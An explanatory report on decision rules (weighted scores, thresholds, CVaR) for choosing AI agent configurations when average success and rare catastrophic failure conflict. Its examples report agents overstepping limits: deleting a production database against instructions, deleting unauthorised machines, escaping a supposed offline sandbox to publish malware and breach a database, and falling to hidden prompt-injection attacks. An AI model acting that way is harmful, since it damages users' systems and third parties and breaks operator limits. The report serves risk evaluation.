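# Choosing between AI agent configurations when average performance and rare catastrophic failure disagree

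## What is being compared, and how can average and tail disagree?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money on a person's behalf. An organisation can usually choose from several versions, which may use models from different developers or have different instructions and permissions, and test them on sample tasks before trusting one with real work. Sometimes the version that finishes the most tasks also does something disastrous more often. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, studies choices like this, in which no option is best on every criterion. Agents add a difficulty because disastrous failures are so rare that most tests contain few or none.

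### Configurations

A configuration is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, reasoning effort (how much the model computes before it acts) and safeguards. Two configurations can share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, presents such a pair. Fable 5 is available to the general public and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of vetted partners. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one of Fable 5's filters goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 is far ahead on skills such as writing exploits.

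An agent's performance and safety depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. This software, which developers call the harness, supplies the tools, stores the agent's memory and enforces its permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairings of models and harnesses on 128 simulated workflows. Each workflow contained an ordinary job for the agent and a malicious instruction hidden in something it had to read, such as a web page or a stored note. With a harness called OpenClaw, the model GLM-5.2 completed 95.3% of the jobs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs. With another harness, Nanobot, the same model completed 92.9% of the jobs, and the attack succeeded in 12.6% of runs.

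Average performance also depends on the pairing of model and harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations on three sets of tasks and found that both the ranking of the models and the best harness for each model changed with the kind of task. The study counted one run per task and did not equalise budgets, so it does not show which component caused which difference. This limitation matters little to an organisation that deploys the whole configuration.

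### Mean score, tail rate, severity and exposure

A configuration's mean score is the share of tasks it completes successfully. A catastrophic action is one that does severe harm and is hard to reverse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the AI assistant of Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted a production database (the live data of a running business) despite instructions not to. The tail rate is the number of catastrophic actions per task. It is named after the tail of a probability distribution, the thin far end that holds the rare extreme outcomes.

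Severity is the amount of harm that one catastrophic action does, and it depends heavily on the surroundings. The same delete command is a nuisance on a test copy and a calamity on a live system without a backup. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, list six things that make an agent's action riskier:

- the harmfulness of what the action directly produces
- the number of people or things it touches
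- their vulnerability
- how much else depends on them
- the lack of any review before the action takes effect
- the difficulty of undoing it afterwards

The researchers then changed these features one at a time in recorded agent sessions and let 20 models continue from the changed scene. Removing the review step made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. The configuration determines whether a person must approve an action, so whoever sets up the agent controls part of this risk.

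Exposure is how many tasks the agent runs, and with what access. A tail rate means little unless the exposure is stated. For example, Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access and found three incidents, about one in 47,000. A later search covered some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, about one in 120 million. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from the denominator, since an automatic scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. A rate measured on one kind of work does not carry over to another kind with different access.

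### A running example

This report uses four invented configurations to compare the rules for choosing. The last two columns show each rate multiplied by 100,000, the number of tasks an organisation has for an agent each year.

| Configuration | Mean score | Tail rate | Successful tasks a year | Expected catastrophic actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 100 |
| B | 86% | 1 in 10,000 | 86,000 | 10 |
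| C | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 |
| D | 81% | 5 in 100,000 | 81,000 | 5 |

A successful task scores 1, an ordinary failure 0, and a catastrophic action −L, where L is the number of successful tasks needed to offset the harm of one catastrophic action. If L is 500, a catastrophic action such as deleting a database cancels the benefit of 500 successful tasks. A run that completes its task but also takes a catastrophic action scores 1 − L.

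The expected numbers are long-run averages. If catastrophic actions occur independently, an organisation that runs C for a year has a 37% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. The example is also simpler than real cases because it treats the tail rates as known, although they are hard to estimate, and gives all four configurations the same tasks, access and L.

A configuration is Pareto-efficient when no other is at least as good on both mean score and tail rate and better on one. All four pass this test, because their order from best to worst mean score (A, B, D, C) is also their order from highest to lowest tail rate. A completes 10,000 more tasks a year than C and on average causes 99 more catastrophic actions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the value of L, or on a limit to what the organisation will tolerate. Further testing can make the numbers in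 the table more precise, but it can't supply either of these.

Checking for Pareto efficiency still does useful work, because real sets of options contain many that nobody should pick. Applied to the results of Bai and colleagues, with attack success in the place of the tail rate, it removes ten of the 14 configurations. A single one, the model MiniMax M3 on the harness Hermes, beats nine of those ten on both counts. Four survive:

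| Configuration | Jobs completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on Nanobot | 92.9% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 on Hermes | 96.1% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 on Hermes | 96.8% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Hermes | 97.6% | 65.4% |

The configuration with the best average completes less than one percentage point more jobs than the runner-up, but attacks on it succeed nearly three times as often. Repeated runs of the same configuration can differ by about a point in completed jobs, so it is uncertain exactly which configurations belong on this list. The attack figures are also not tail rates as defined above, because every workflow contained an attack and many of the resulting harms were well short of catastrophic.

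### Why the average and the tail come apart

Average performance and tail risk can disagree partly because of how agents handle obstacles in difficult tasks, such as a missing file, a mismatched name or a denied permission. Some obstacles are accidents that a good worker would get around, and others are boundaries that someone set on purpose. An agent that gets around nearly all of them will complete more tasks but also cross more boundaries.

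OpenAI found this pattern while preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continued recorded coding sessions from OpenAI staff from the same points, and the results were graded for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The new model more often reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one case from internal use, a user authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines, killed their running processes and deleted working files, some of which may have held unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, and it has seen stronger effects when the instructions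 emphasise persistence. This explanation is inferred from observation, and the absolute rates were low. Still, an organisation that wants more tasks finished is likely to raise the reasoning effort and instruct the agent to persist.

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a model's propensity to keep trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise in which it was wrongly told that it had no internet access. Still pursuing the exercise, it got online and published malicious software in a public repository from which programmers install packages. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

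A configuration with a better average can also have a better tail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, yet drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that, in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Better training can thus improve both criteria at once, which makes the choice between two such models easy. The choice is harder once an organisation has discarded every configuration that another one beats on one criterion and at least matches on the other. Among those that remain, any configuration with a higher mean score than another also has a higher tail rate, by the definition of Pareto efficiency.

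The other part of the explanation is arithmetical. Suppose the organisation tests A on 1,000 tasks and one run ends in a catastrophic action. Counted as an ordinary failure, that run lowers the mean score by a tenth of a percentage point, while chance alone moves the score by about one point in either direction. If the agent completed its task and also did the damage, the score does not fall at all. In 59% of the OpenClaw runs that Bai and colleagues recorded, the agent did the user's job and the attack also took effect. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from deleted files.

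Including a safety score in the average does not fix this. Rabanser and colleagues calculate one by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the product from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits minor violations in 4% of them. A grave violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, but deleting a production database may be thousands of times as bad as a small lapse. The researchers leave the safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

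Another remedy is to look at the worst run directly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the lowest result among the tested runs beside the mean, because the worst case is what engineers must respond to urgently. But a handful of runs is too few to reliably catch failures as rare as those in the example. A set of ten runs of A would include a catastrophic action only about 1% of the time.

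### How a lower tail rate can go with greater risk

The expected harm in a year is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = number of tasks × tail rate × severity

A lower tail rate reduces the harm only if the other two do not rise enough to offset it. Anthropic made this argument in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure (a model is aligned if it behaves as its developer intends), but said it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

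The card explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and follow the expert to more remote places. Anthropic gives three reasons why the same holds for the model. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a misunderstanding or a bad aim. It often works in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, which weakens casual supervision and makes it less likely that anyone stops a bad action in time. And because it usually performs well, people give it more freedom and powerful access and watch it less, which increases exposure to its failures.

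This is Anthropic's belief, based on incidents rather than a calculation. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Reckless actions were rarer than with earlier models, but their consequences tended to be more dramatic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a secondary summary of the card, puts the final model's failure rate on a test of destructive actions at 0.8%, against 8.2% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. If those figures held in real use, about ten times the exposure at the same severity would cancel the improvement. Exposure was growing. In a separate risk report, Anthropic noted that staff and customers used Mythos Preview more autonomously than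 any earlier model.

The same thing could happen in the running example. Suppose the organisation replaces A with B, and catastrophic actions fall from 100 to 10 a year. Because of this improvement, it gives B four times as many tasks and access to systems where a mistake does five times as much harm. B now causes 40 catastrophic actions a year, which do as much harm as 200 of the old ones. Total harm has doubled, even though the tail rate is still a tenth of what it was under A.

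OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. The model's rate of flagged misbehaviour fell by about half, but it was also the first model to reach the level OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI tightened its protections and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all external use of the model with tools. An organisation that compares configurations by tail rate alone assumes that it will use each of them in the same way.

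### Four rules for choosing

Four kinds of rule can settle the choice among A, B, C and D:

- A weighted rule chooses the configuration with the highest weighted sum of the criteria.
- A lexicographic rule chooses the best configuration on the first criterion, here the tail rate, and uses the second only to break ties.
- A threshold rule discards every configuration whose tail rate is above a fixed limit and takes the best mean score among the rest.
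- A veto rule excludes an option after one failed test or one objection, whatever its other scores.

The weighted rule is compensatory, which means a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. The other three are non-compensatory, because each contains a point at which no improvement elsewhere helps. Suppose that engineers improved A until it succeeded on every task, with its tail rate still at 1 in 1,000. That improvement might lead to A being chosen under a weighted rule, depending on L. It would change nothing under a lexicographic rule that puts safety first, since C would still have the lower tail rate. A threshold rule with a limit of 1 in 5,000 would still exclude A, and would compare B, C and D on mean score alone. Rabanser and colleagues use a non-compensatory rule, treating any deterioration in their safety measures as a hard constraint, whatever the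 agent's other scores.

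## What does a weighted score assume?

A weighted score turns several criteria into a single number. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, give the usual formula:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is an option's result on criterion i, the function vᵢ converts that result into a value, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the option with the highest total ranks first.

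With only two criteria the formula becomes simpler. Write m for the mean score and r for the tail rate, and suppose that value rises in a straight line with m and falls in a straight line with r. Then only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, and the score can take this form:

score = m − L × r

This is also the expected value of one task in the running example, where a success adds 1 and a catastrophic action subtracts L. Maximising the weighted score therefore leads to the same choice here as maximising expected value, and the only number left to choose is L, the weight given to a catastrophe.

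The table shows the value of a year's work, in successful tasks, at four prices:

| L | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89,000 | 85,900 | 79,990 | 80,950 | A |
| 100 | 80,000 | 85,000 | 79,900 | 80,500 | B |
| 500 | 40,000 | 81,000 | 79,500 | 78,500 | B |
| 2,000 | −110,000 | 66,000 | 78,000 | 71,000 | C |

Moving from A to B gives up 4,000 successful tasks a year and avoids 90 catastrophic actions, so B is better than A if L exceeds 4,000/90, or about 44. Moving from B to C gives up another 6,000 successful tasks and avoids nine more catastrophic actions, so C is better than B if L exceeds 6,000/9, or about 667.

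The formula assumes that ten catastrophic actions are exactly ten times as bad as one. A company that could survive one lost database in a year but not ten would reject this, and might prefer a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The formula also uses the same L for every configuration. If B's rare failures did five times as much harm as A's, B would need an L five times as high.

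### Why D never wins

D beats C when L is below 250 and beats B when L is above 1,000. No value of L satisfies both conditions, so D never ranks first, although it is Pareto-efficient.

The reason is visible on a graph with tail rate on the horizontal axis and mean score on the vertical axis. At D's tail rate, a straight line from B to C passes through a mean score of 82.7%, and D lies below it at 81%. If D succeeded on 83% of tasks, it would lie above the line and win for any L between 600 and 750.

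A weighted sum can miss some efficient options whatever the weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls an efficient result "supported" if some set of weights would select it and "unsupported" if none would. Supported results lie on the edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the options. If every weight is positive, the winner is always efficient. According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), each efficient option can be selected by some set of weights if the set of achievable results has no dents on its efficient side. With a short list of separate agent configurations, there is no such guarantee.

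A weighted sum can exclude nearly all efficient designs when the curve they form bends the wrong way. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weights on such a curve. The weighted sum selected only the two ends, where one criterion is as good as possible and the other as bad as possible. Adjusting the weights to find a compromise on a curve like this makes the choice jump from one end to the other.

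Whether this is a defect depends on what the organisation values. If it considers each catastrophic action as bad as losing a fixed number of successful tasks, D should lose, because another option scores better whatever that number is. The limit is a problem when the number changes with the success rate or the tail rate. Under one alternative that Frommann tested, an option's rank depends mainly on its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is 90% success and a tail rate of 1 in 100,000, and shortfalls in the tail rate are multiplied by 1,500, D's largest shortfall is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for C, 0.135 for B and almost 1.5 for A, so D wins.

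### A weight is an exchange rate

The ratio of a scorecard's weights sets how many extra successful tasks make up for one catastrophic action. People often read the weights as degrees of importance instead, and give safety most of the weight because it matters most. Suppose a scorecard adds 10% of the success rate to 90% of the share of tasks without a catastrophic action. It looks very cautious, but its weights set L at 9, so ten extra successful tasks would more than make up for a deleted production database. A wins with 98.9 points, ahead of B with 98.6 and C with 98.0. Safety would need about 98% of the weight before B overtook A.

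The weight has so little effect because the safety scores barely differ. Even A avoids catastrophe in 99.9% of its tasks. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, combines scores for outcome safety, awareness and task utility in a weighted sum. It gives outcome safety the largest weight because that score directly verifies whether the agent avoided harm. This is a good reason to measure outcome safety, but it doesn't establish how much utility a given loss of safety is worth. The same weight would also have much less influence in ordinary work, where nearly every task ends safely, than in tests that deliberately expose agents to danger.

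Decision analysts therefore treat the ratio of two weights as an exchange rate. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for doing less well on another. To find it, analysts ask people to imagine an option at its worst level on every criterion and say which criteria they would rather improve to the best level, a change called a "swing". Parnell and Trainor trace this question to a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

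In the running example, the imaginary configuration has a mean score of 80% and a tail rate of 1 in 1,000. The organisation can raise the mean score to 90%, which yields 10,000 more successful tasks a year, or cut the tail rate to 1 in 100,000, which prevents 99 catastrophic actions. If its managers give the cut in the tail rate 100 points and the rise in the mean score 20, they are treating 99 catastrophic actions as being as bad as 50,000 lost tasks. L is then about 505, and B is the better choice.

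A criterion can be very important in general and still deserve a small swing weight. The British government's guidance for analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is vital, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little influence on which one the family buys. Parnell and Trainor found this hard to teach. Their students said they understood swing weights, but went back to rating importance when they knew the subject well.

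### How rescaling can reverse a choice

Many scorecards first rescale each criterion so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. This puts percentages and tiny probabilities on the same scale, but it also makes the meaning of a weight depend on which options are being compared.

Give the two rescaled criteria equal weights, and B wins. Now add a fifth configuration, E, with a mean score of 85% and a tail rate of 1 in 100. E is worse than A on both counts, so nobody should choose it. Its presence nevertheless makes A the winner:

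| Configuration | Score without E | Score with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| E | – | 0.25 |

Without E, A has the worst tail rate on the list and scores 0 for it. Adding E, whose tail rate is much worse, stretches the scale about tenfold and raises A's tail-rate score to 0.90. The weights are still equal, but they now equate one catastrophic action with about 10 successful tasks, down from about 101.

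Specialists call such a change rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of it to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the others in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. This popular method builds weights and scores from pairwise comparisons. Saaty and Vargas replied that a reversal can be legitimate, because a new option may change the context of the decision. That defence has some force when the new option carries information, for instance by revealing that a much safer agent is technically possible. It does not help here, because E changes neither what A and B do nor how much harm a deleted database causes.

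In principle, the organisation could repair the weights by asking the swing question again. With E on the list, the swing in the tail rate would prevent 999 catastrophic actions a year instead of 99, so the tail rate's weight should rise to about ten times that of the mean score. People rarely adjust that much. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects experiments that measured the adjustment on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Two found averages of 0.34. In another, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs.

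Monat recommends fixing the ends of each scale in advance, from experience rather than from the current list. That stops E from influencing the result, but choosing the ends also sets L. Suppose the mean score runs from 0 to 100% and the weights are equal. If the tail-rate scale runs from zero to 1 in 100, L is 100 and B wins. If it runs from zero to 1 in 1,000, L is 1,000 and C wins.

Another precaution is to remove inferior options before weighing the rest. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) does this when choosing language models for agents by energy, cost and time, with safety as a constraint outside the weighted score. This screen would remove E, but it would keep a configuration with a mean score of 91% and a tail rate of 1 in 100, because that configuration is not inferior to any other option. Including it would also make A the winner. The safest course is to skip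 the rescaling and state L directly, in successful tasks per catastrophic action.

### The case for stating a price

Using a single weight for catastrophic actions keeps an organisation's decisions consistent with one another. Without one, two departments can each follow their own judgement and together do worse on both completed tasks and catastrophic actions than if they had made the same choice. Suppose each runs 100,000 tasks a year. One is not very worried about the risk and chooses A, and the other is very cautious and chooses C. Together they complete 170,000 tasks and expect 101 catastrophic actions. If both had chosen B, they would have completed 172,000 tasks and expected only 20 catastrophic actions.

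Stating a value for L also gives colleagues something specific to check and criticize, which a statement like "Safety is our top priority" does not. If L is 500, they can ask how much damage deleted databases have caused in the past and whether the figure includes harm to customers.

L need not be exact, either. B wins for any L between 44 and 667, so a manager who sets L at 100 and another who sets it at 500 can both choose B without resolving their disagreement. Parnell and Trainor recommend recording disagreements that discussion cannot resolve and testing whether they change the result. Often they do not change it. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, replaced unequal weights on four stages of the work with equal ones, and the overall order of the seven models stayed the same. However, the stages were linked, so failure at one could prevent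 success at later ones. Weights have more influence when the criteria favor different options, as mean score and tail rate do here.

### Who decides what L is?

Disagreement about L is harder to manage when the proposed values fall on opposite sides of a switching point. The engineers who use an agent benefit from its higher output, while the customers whose records it might delete bear much of the harm. The engineers may set L at 30 and the customers at 3,000, and no one can tell which is right from facts about the agents. Averaging the two values gives 1,515, which selects C, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates.

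An organisation can instead choose the option with the best result under the least favourable plausible weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the use of average weights in two hospital planning problems. The two methods led to different decisions in ten of 16 comparisons for outpatient appointments and five of six for emergency departments. They also disagree in the running example. If L lies between 100 and 1,000, the midpoint of 550 selects B, but the least favourable value is always 1,000, which selects C. The dispute is then about where to set the upper end of the range.

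Asking a language model for the weights does not remove the problem. Boresta and colleagues had models play patients, physicians and operations staff and choose between pairs of emergency-department plans. The choices depended largely on which plan came first in the question. Only two of the six combinations of model and role showed evidence that differences between the plans helped predict the choice.

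Whoever sets the weights can also steer the result. In one example from the British guidance, one option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and lowering two others puts the runner-up ahead, by 83 to 82.5. A manager who has seen the test results and wants A can propose an L of 40, add a very weak fifth option before rescaling, or stretch the scale for the tail rate. All three look like technical details. Fixing L before the tests begin makes it harder to steer the result, and publishing the switching points lets others see how much the result depends on L.

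### When severity has no finite average

So far L has been a single number. Real catastrophic actions differ in severity, so L has to be an average, and some distributions have no finite average. Suppose that 90% of catastrophic actions each cancel out the benefit of 100 successful tasks, 9% cancel out 1,000, 0.9% cancel out 10,000, and so on without limit, with each tenfold increase in harm ten times rarer. Every level adds 90 to the average, so the average is infinite.

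The organisation can end the sum by assuming a maximum loss per action. If the maximum is 100 million tasks, and that top level takes all the remaining probability, L is 640 and B wins. If the maximum is one billion, L is 730 and C wins. The choice between B and C then depends on a level of harm that only one catastrophic action in ten million would reach. At ten catastrophic actions a year, B would reach it about once in a million years, so no test could show whether that level belongs in the calculation.

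*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a deeper version of this problem. In its model, future consumption varies by chance, and people must estimate the size of the variation from a limited number of observations. If they knew the size, extreme losses might be very unlikely. Since they don't, they must average over all the sizes that fit the observations. This average has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme losses shrinks much more slowly as the losses grow. The value of one more unit of consumption also rises steeply as people become poorer. In the paper's main example, it rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount that a risk-averse person should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is infinite, and it remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

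Weitzman got a usable answer by adding a parameter like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation or the natural world as a whole. The analysis then depends critically on that parameter, just as the choice between B and C depended on the ceiling. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the infinite result holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations.

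An expected-value calculation is much more trustworthy when an agent's access limits the harm it can do. If an agent can reach only one database, and that database has a recent backup, its owner can estimate the most harm it could cause. There is no obvious limit for an agent that can publish software for strangers to install, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the worst of Anthropic's incidents. Restricting an agent's permissions can make its worst-case harm easier to estimate.

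### Do other rules avoid the trade-off?

Defenders of weights reply that an organisation sets a weight implicitly even if it declines to state one. Of any two efficient options, each is better on one criterion and worse on another, so choosing between them implies a bound on L. An organisation that puts safety strictly first and chooses C over B gives up 6,000 successful tasks a year to prevent nine catastrophic actions. Judged by expected value, it acts as if L were at least 667. An organisation whose threshold rule excludes A and selects B acts as if L were at least 44. On this view, the organisation should ask whether it would openly defend the implied figure.

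The reply is convincing when only two options are compared, but it does not show that every sensible rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Suppose an organisation sets a limit of 5 catastrophic actions in 100,000 tasks. The limit excludes A and B, and the organisation chooses D over C because D has a higher mean score. Preferring D to B implies an L of at least 1,000, while preferring D to C implies an L of at most 250, so no single value of L is consistent with both preferences. An organisation that wants D must believe either that the harm from catastrophic actions does not grow in proportion to their number, or that staying within the limit is valuable in itself.

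## How much extra weight should the worst outcomes get?

A company that could survive one lost database in a year but not ten has a reason to be risk-averse, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. Theorists have built risk aversion into choice rules by changing the value of each outcome, looking only at the worst cases, or changing the weight of each probability.

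### Curving the utility function

In expected utility theory, every outcome has a number, its utility, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility. The weighted rule is a special case in which harm is proportional to the number of catastrophic actions. A risk-averse organisation can instead make harm rise faster than that number, for example by counting n catastrophic actions in a year as equal to K × n² lost tasks, so that ten are a hundred times as bad as one. If the actions occur independently and their expected number is λ, the average of n² is λ + λ², which is 10,100 for A, 110 for B, 2 for C and 30 for D.

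B now beats C only if K is below about 56, whereas with linear weighting B stays ahead until L reaches 667. If K is 100, C is better because a year with it is worth 79,800 successful tasks, compared with 75,000 for B.

The curve makes a difference because it applies to the whole year. A task in the example ends in a success, an ordinary failure or a catastrophe, so a curve applied to each task separately could only stretch the gaps between these three values, which amounts to choosing a higher L.

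A single curve also combines how bad an outcome is with how much the decision-maker dislikes risk, and an organisation may want to keep these separate. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares two diners who avoid a fashionable restaurant. One dislikes the food, and the other likes it but doesn't want to risk finding no free table. A utility function can give both diners the same numbers. Likewise, a high K may reflect data losses that compound when repeated, which colleagues can check against past incidents, or only the manager's nervousness.

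### Value at risk and CVaR

Another approach leaves the values alone and looks only at the bad end of the distribution. Banks long relied on value at risk, or VaR. If Z is the outcome of one task and α is the share of worst cases under study, then:

VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the upper edge of a chosen share of the worst cases. (Finance papers usually reverse the sign and report it as a loss.) When that share is 1%, VaR is zero for all four configurations. Even A takes a catastrophic action in only 0.1% of its tasks, so the edge of its worst 1% falls among the ordinary failures. VaR would still be zero if each catastrophe wiped out the value of a billion tasks.

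Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over all the worst cases instead of reading off the edge:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_p from p = 0 to p = α

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) uses another name for the same measure and warns against the shortcut of averaging every outcome that is no better than VaR. The shortcut fails when many cases have the same value. For A at a share of 1%, it averages all of A's unsuccessful tasks, which are 10% of the total, and gives −0.01L. The correct figure is −0.1L, ten times as bad, because it includes only enough ordinary failures to fill the worst 1%.

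### Why coherent measures exclude value at risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". In the version that Acerbi and Tasche give, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** an activity that can never make a loss has no positive risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two activities together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
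- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every gain and loss by the same number multiplies the risk by that number.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain gain reduces the risk by exactly that gain.

VaR breaks the second rule. Suppose a team gives A six tasks a day and counts only the harm from catastrophic actions. The chance of at least one such action in a day is 0.6%, so the team's VaR at 1% is zero. If a second team does the same, the chance of at least one catastrophic action across both teams is 1.2%, so their joint VaR is the full harm of one catastrophe, even though each team's own VaR is zero.

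This matters to any organisation that checks risk department by department. Acerbi and Tasche point out that a regulator wants to be sure a bank has enough capital whenever each of its branches does, which VaR cannot guarantee. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* adds that firms often compute a separate VaR for each branch and desk. CVaR has all four properties. In *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, Tasche (2002) describes it as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and is never lower than VaR.

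Coherent risk measures satisfy positive homogeneity, which implies that a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as risky. A company that could survive only the smaller loss would disagree. It needs to combine the coherent measure with a curved utility function, or use a different rule.

### What CVaR chooses in the example

The table gives the CVaR of a single task when L is 500, assuming that a run with a catastrophic action does not also complete its task:

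| Share of worst tasks | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 | Tie |
| 0.1% | −500 | −50 | −5 | −25 | C |
| 1% | −50 | −5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | C |
| 10% | −5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.25 | C |
| 20% | −2 | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.075 | B |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.795 | 0.785 | B |

Whether CVaR covers the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the worst 10%, or any share in between, it ranks the configurations by tail rate alone. Every configuration fails in at least 10% of its tasks, so the worst 10% contains no successes and the mean score doesn't affect the ranking. L doesn't affect it either, because it multiplies all four figures equally. CVaR would rank C first even if a catastrophe cancelled only ten successful tasks, a loss at which expected value favours A. An agent that refused every task would score zero on CVaR and beat all four.

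When the share is the worst 20% of tasks or more, the configurations rank exactly as they do by expected value. Even C fails in only 20% of its tasks, so any tasks added beyond that share are successes, which count equally for every configuration. Between 10% and 20%, the winner depends on L. When L is 500, the winner changes from C to B at a share of 18.5%. The worst 0.001% of tasks are all catastrophes for every configuration, so all four tie.

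In this example, the choice between a 5% and a 25% share therefore decides the result, because it determines whether 6,000 successful tasks a year count at all.

### How researchers choose the share

Two research groups applied tail measures to language models in 2026, and both had to choose a share. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made the share an input to the model, so users can ask for more or less caution without retraining. Earlier methods needed a separate model for each share. During training, a second model scored several responses to each prompt, and the first model learned to raise the average score of the worst ones. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, on shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it on the shares in between.

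On a test of harmful responses, where a higher score is safer, the adjustable model scored 8.54 over the worst 20% of responses. A model trained for that share scored 8.58, and a model trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57. An untrained model that was told which share to aim for scored 0.98. The share a model was trained for therefore had a large effect on how it behaved in bad cases, and a single adjustable model could cover a range of shares.

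The paper does not specify which share to use. Liu and colleagues found no "universally accepted operational procedure" for choosing it in any field that uses CVaR. Practitioners follow a regulation or try several values and see how much the answer changes. Studies of energy systems often use shares between 1% and 10%. In the running example, an organisation that tried shares across that range would choose C every time, because none of those calculations takes the mean score into account. It could mistake this agreement for evidence that the result is robust.

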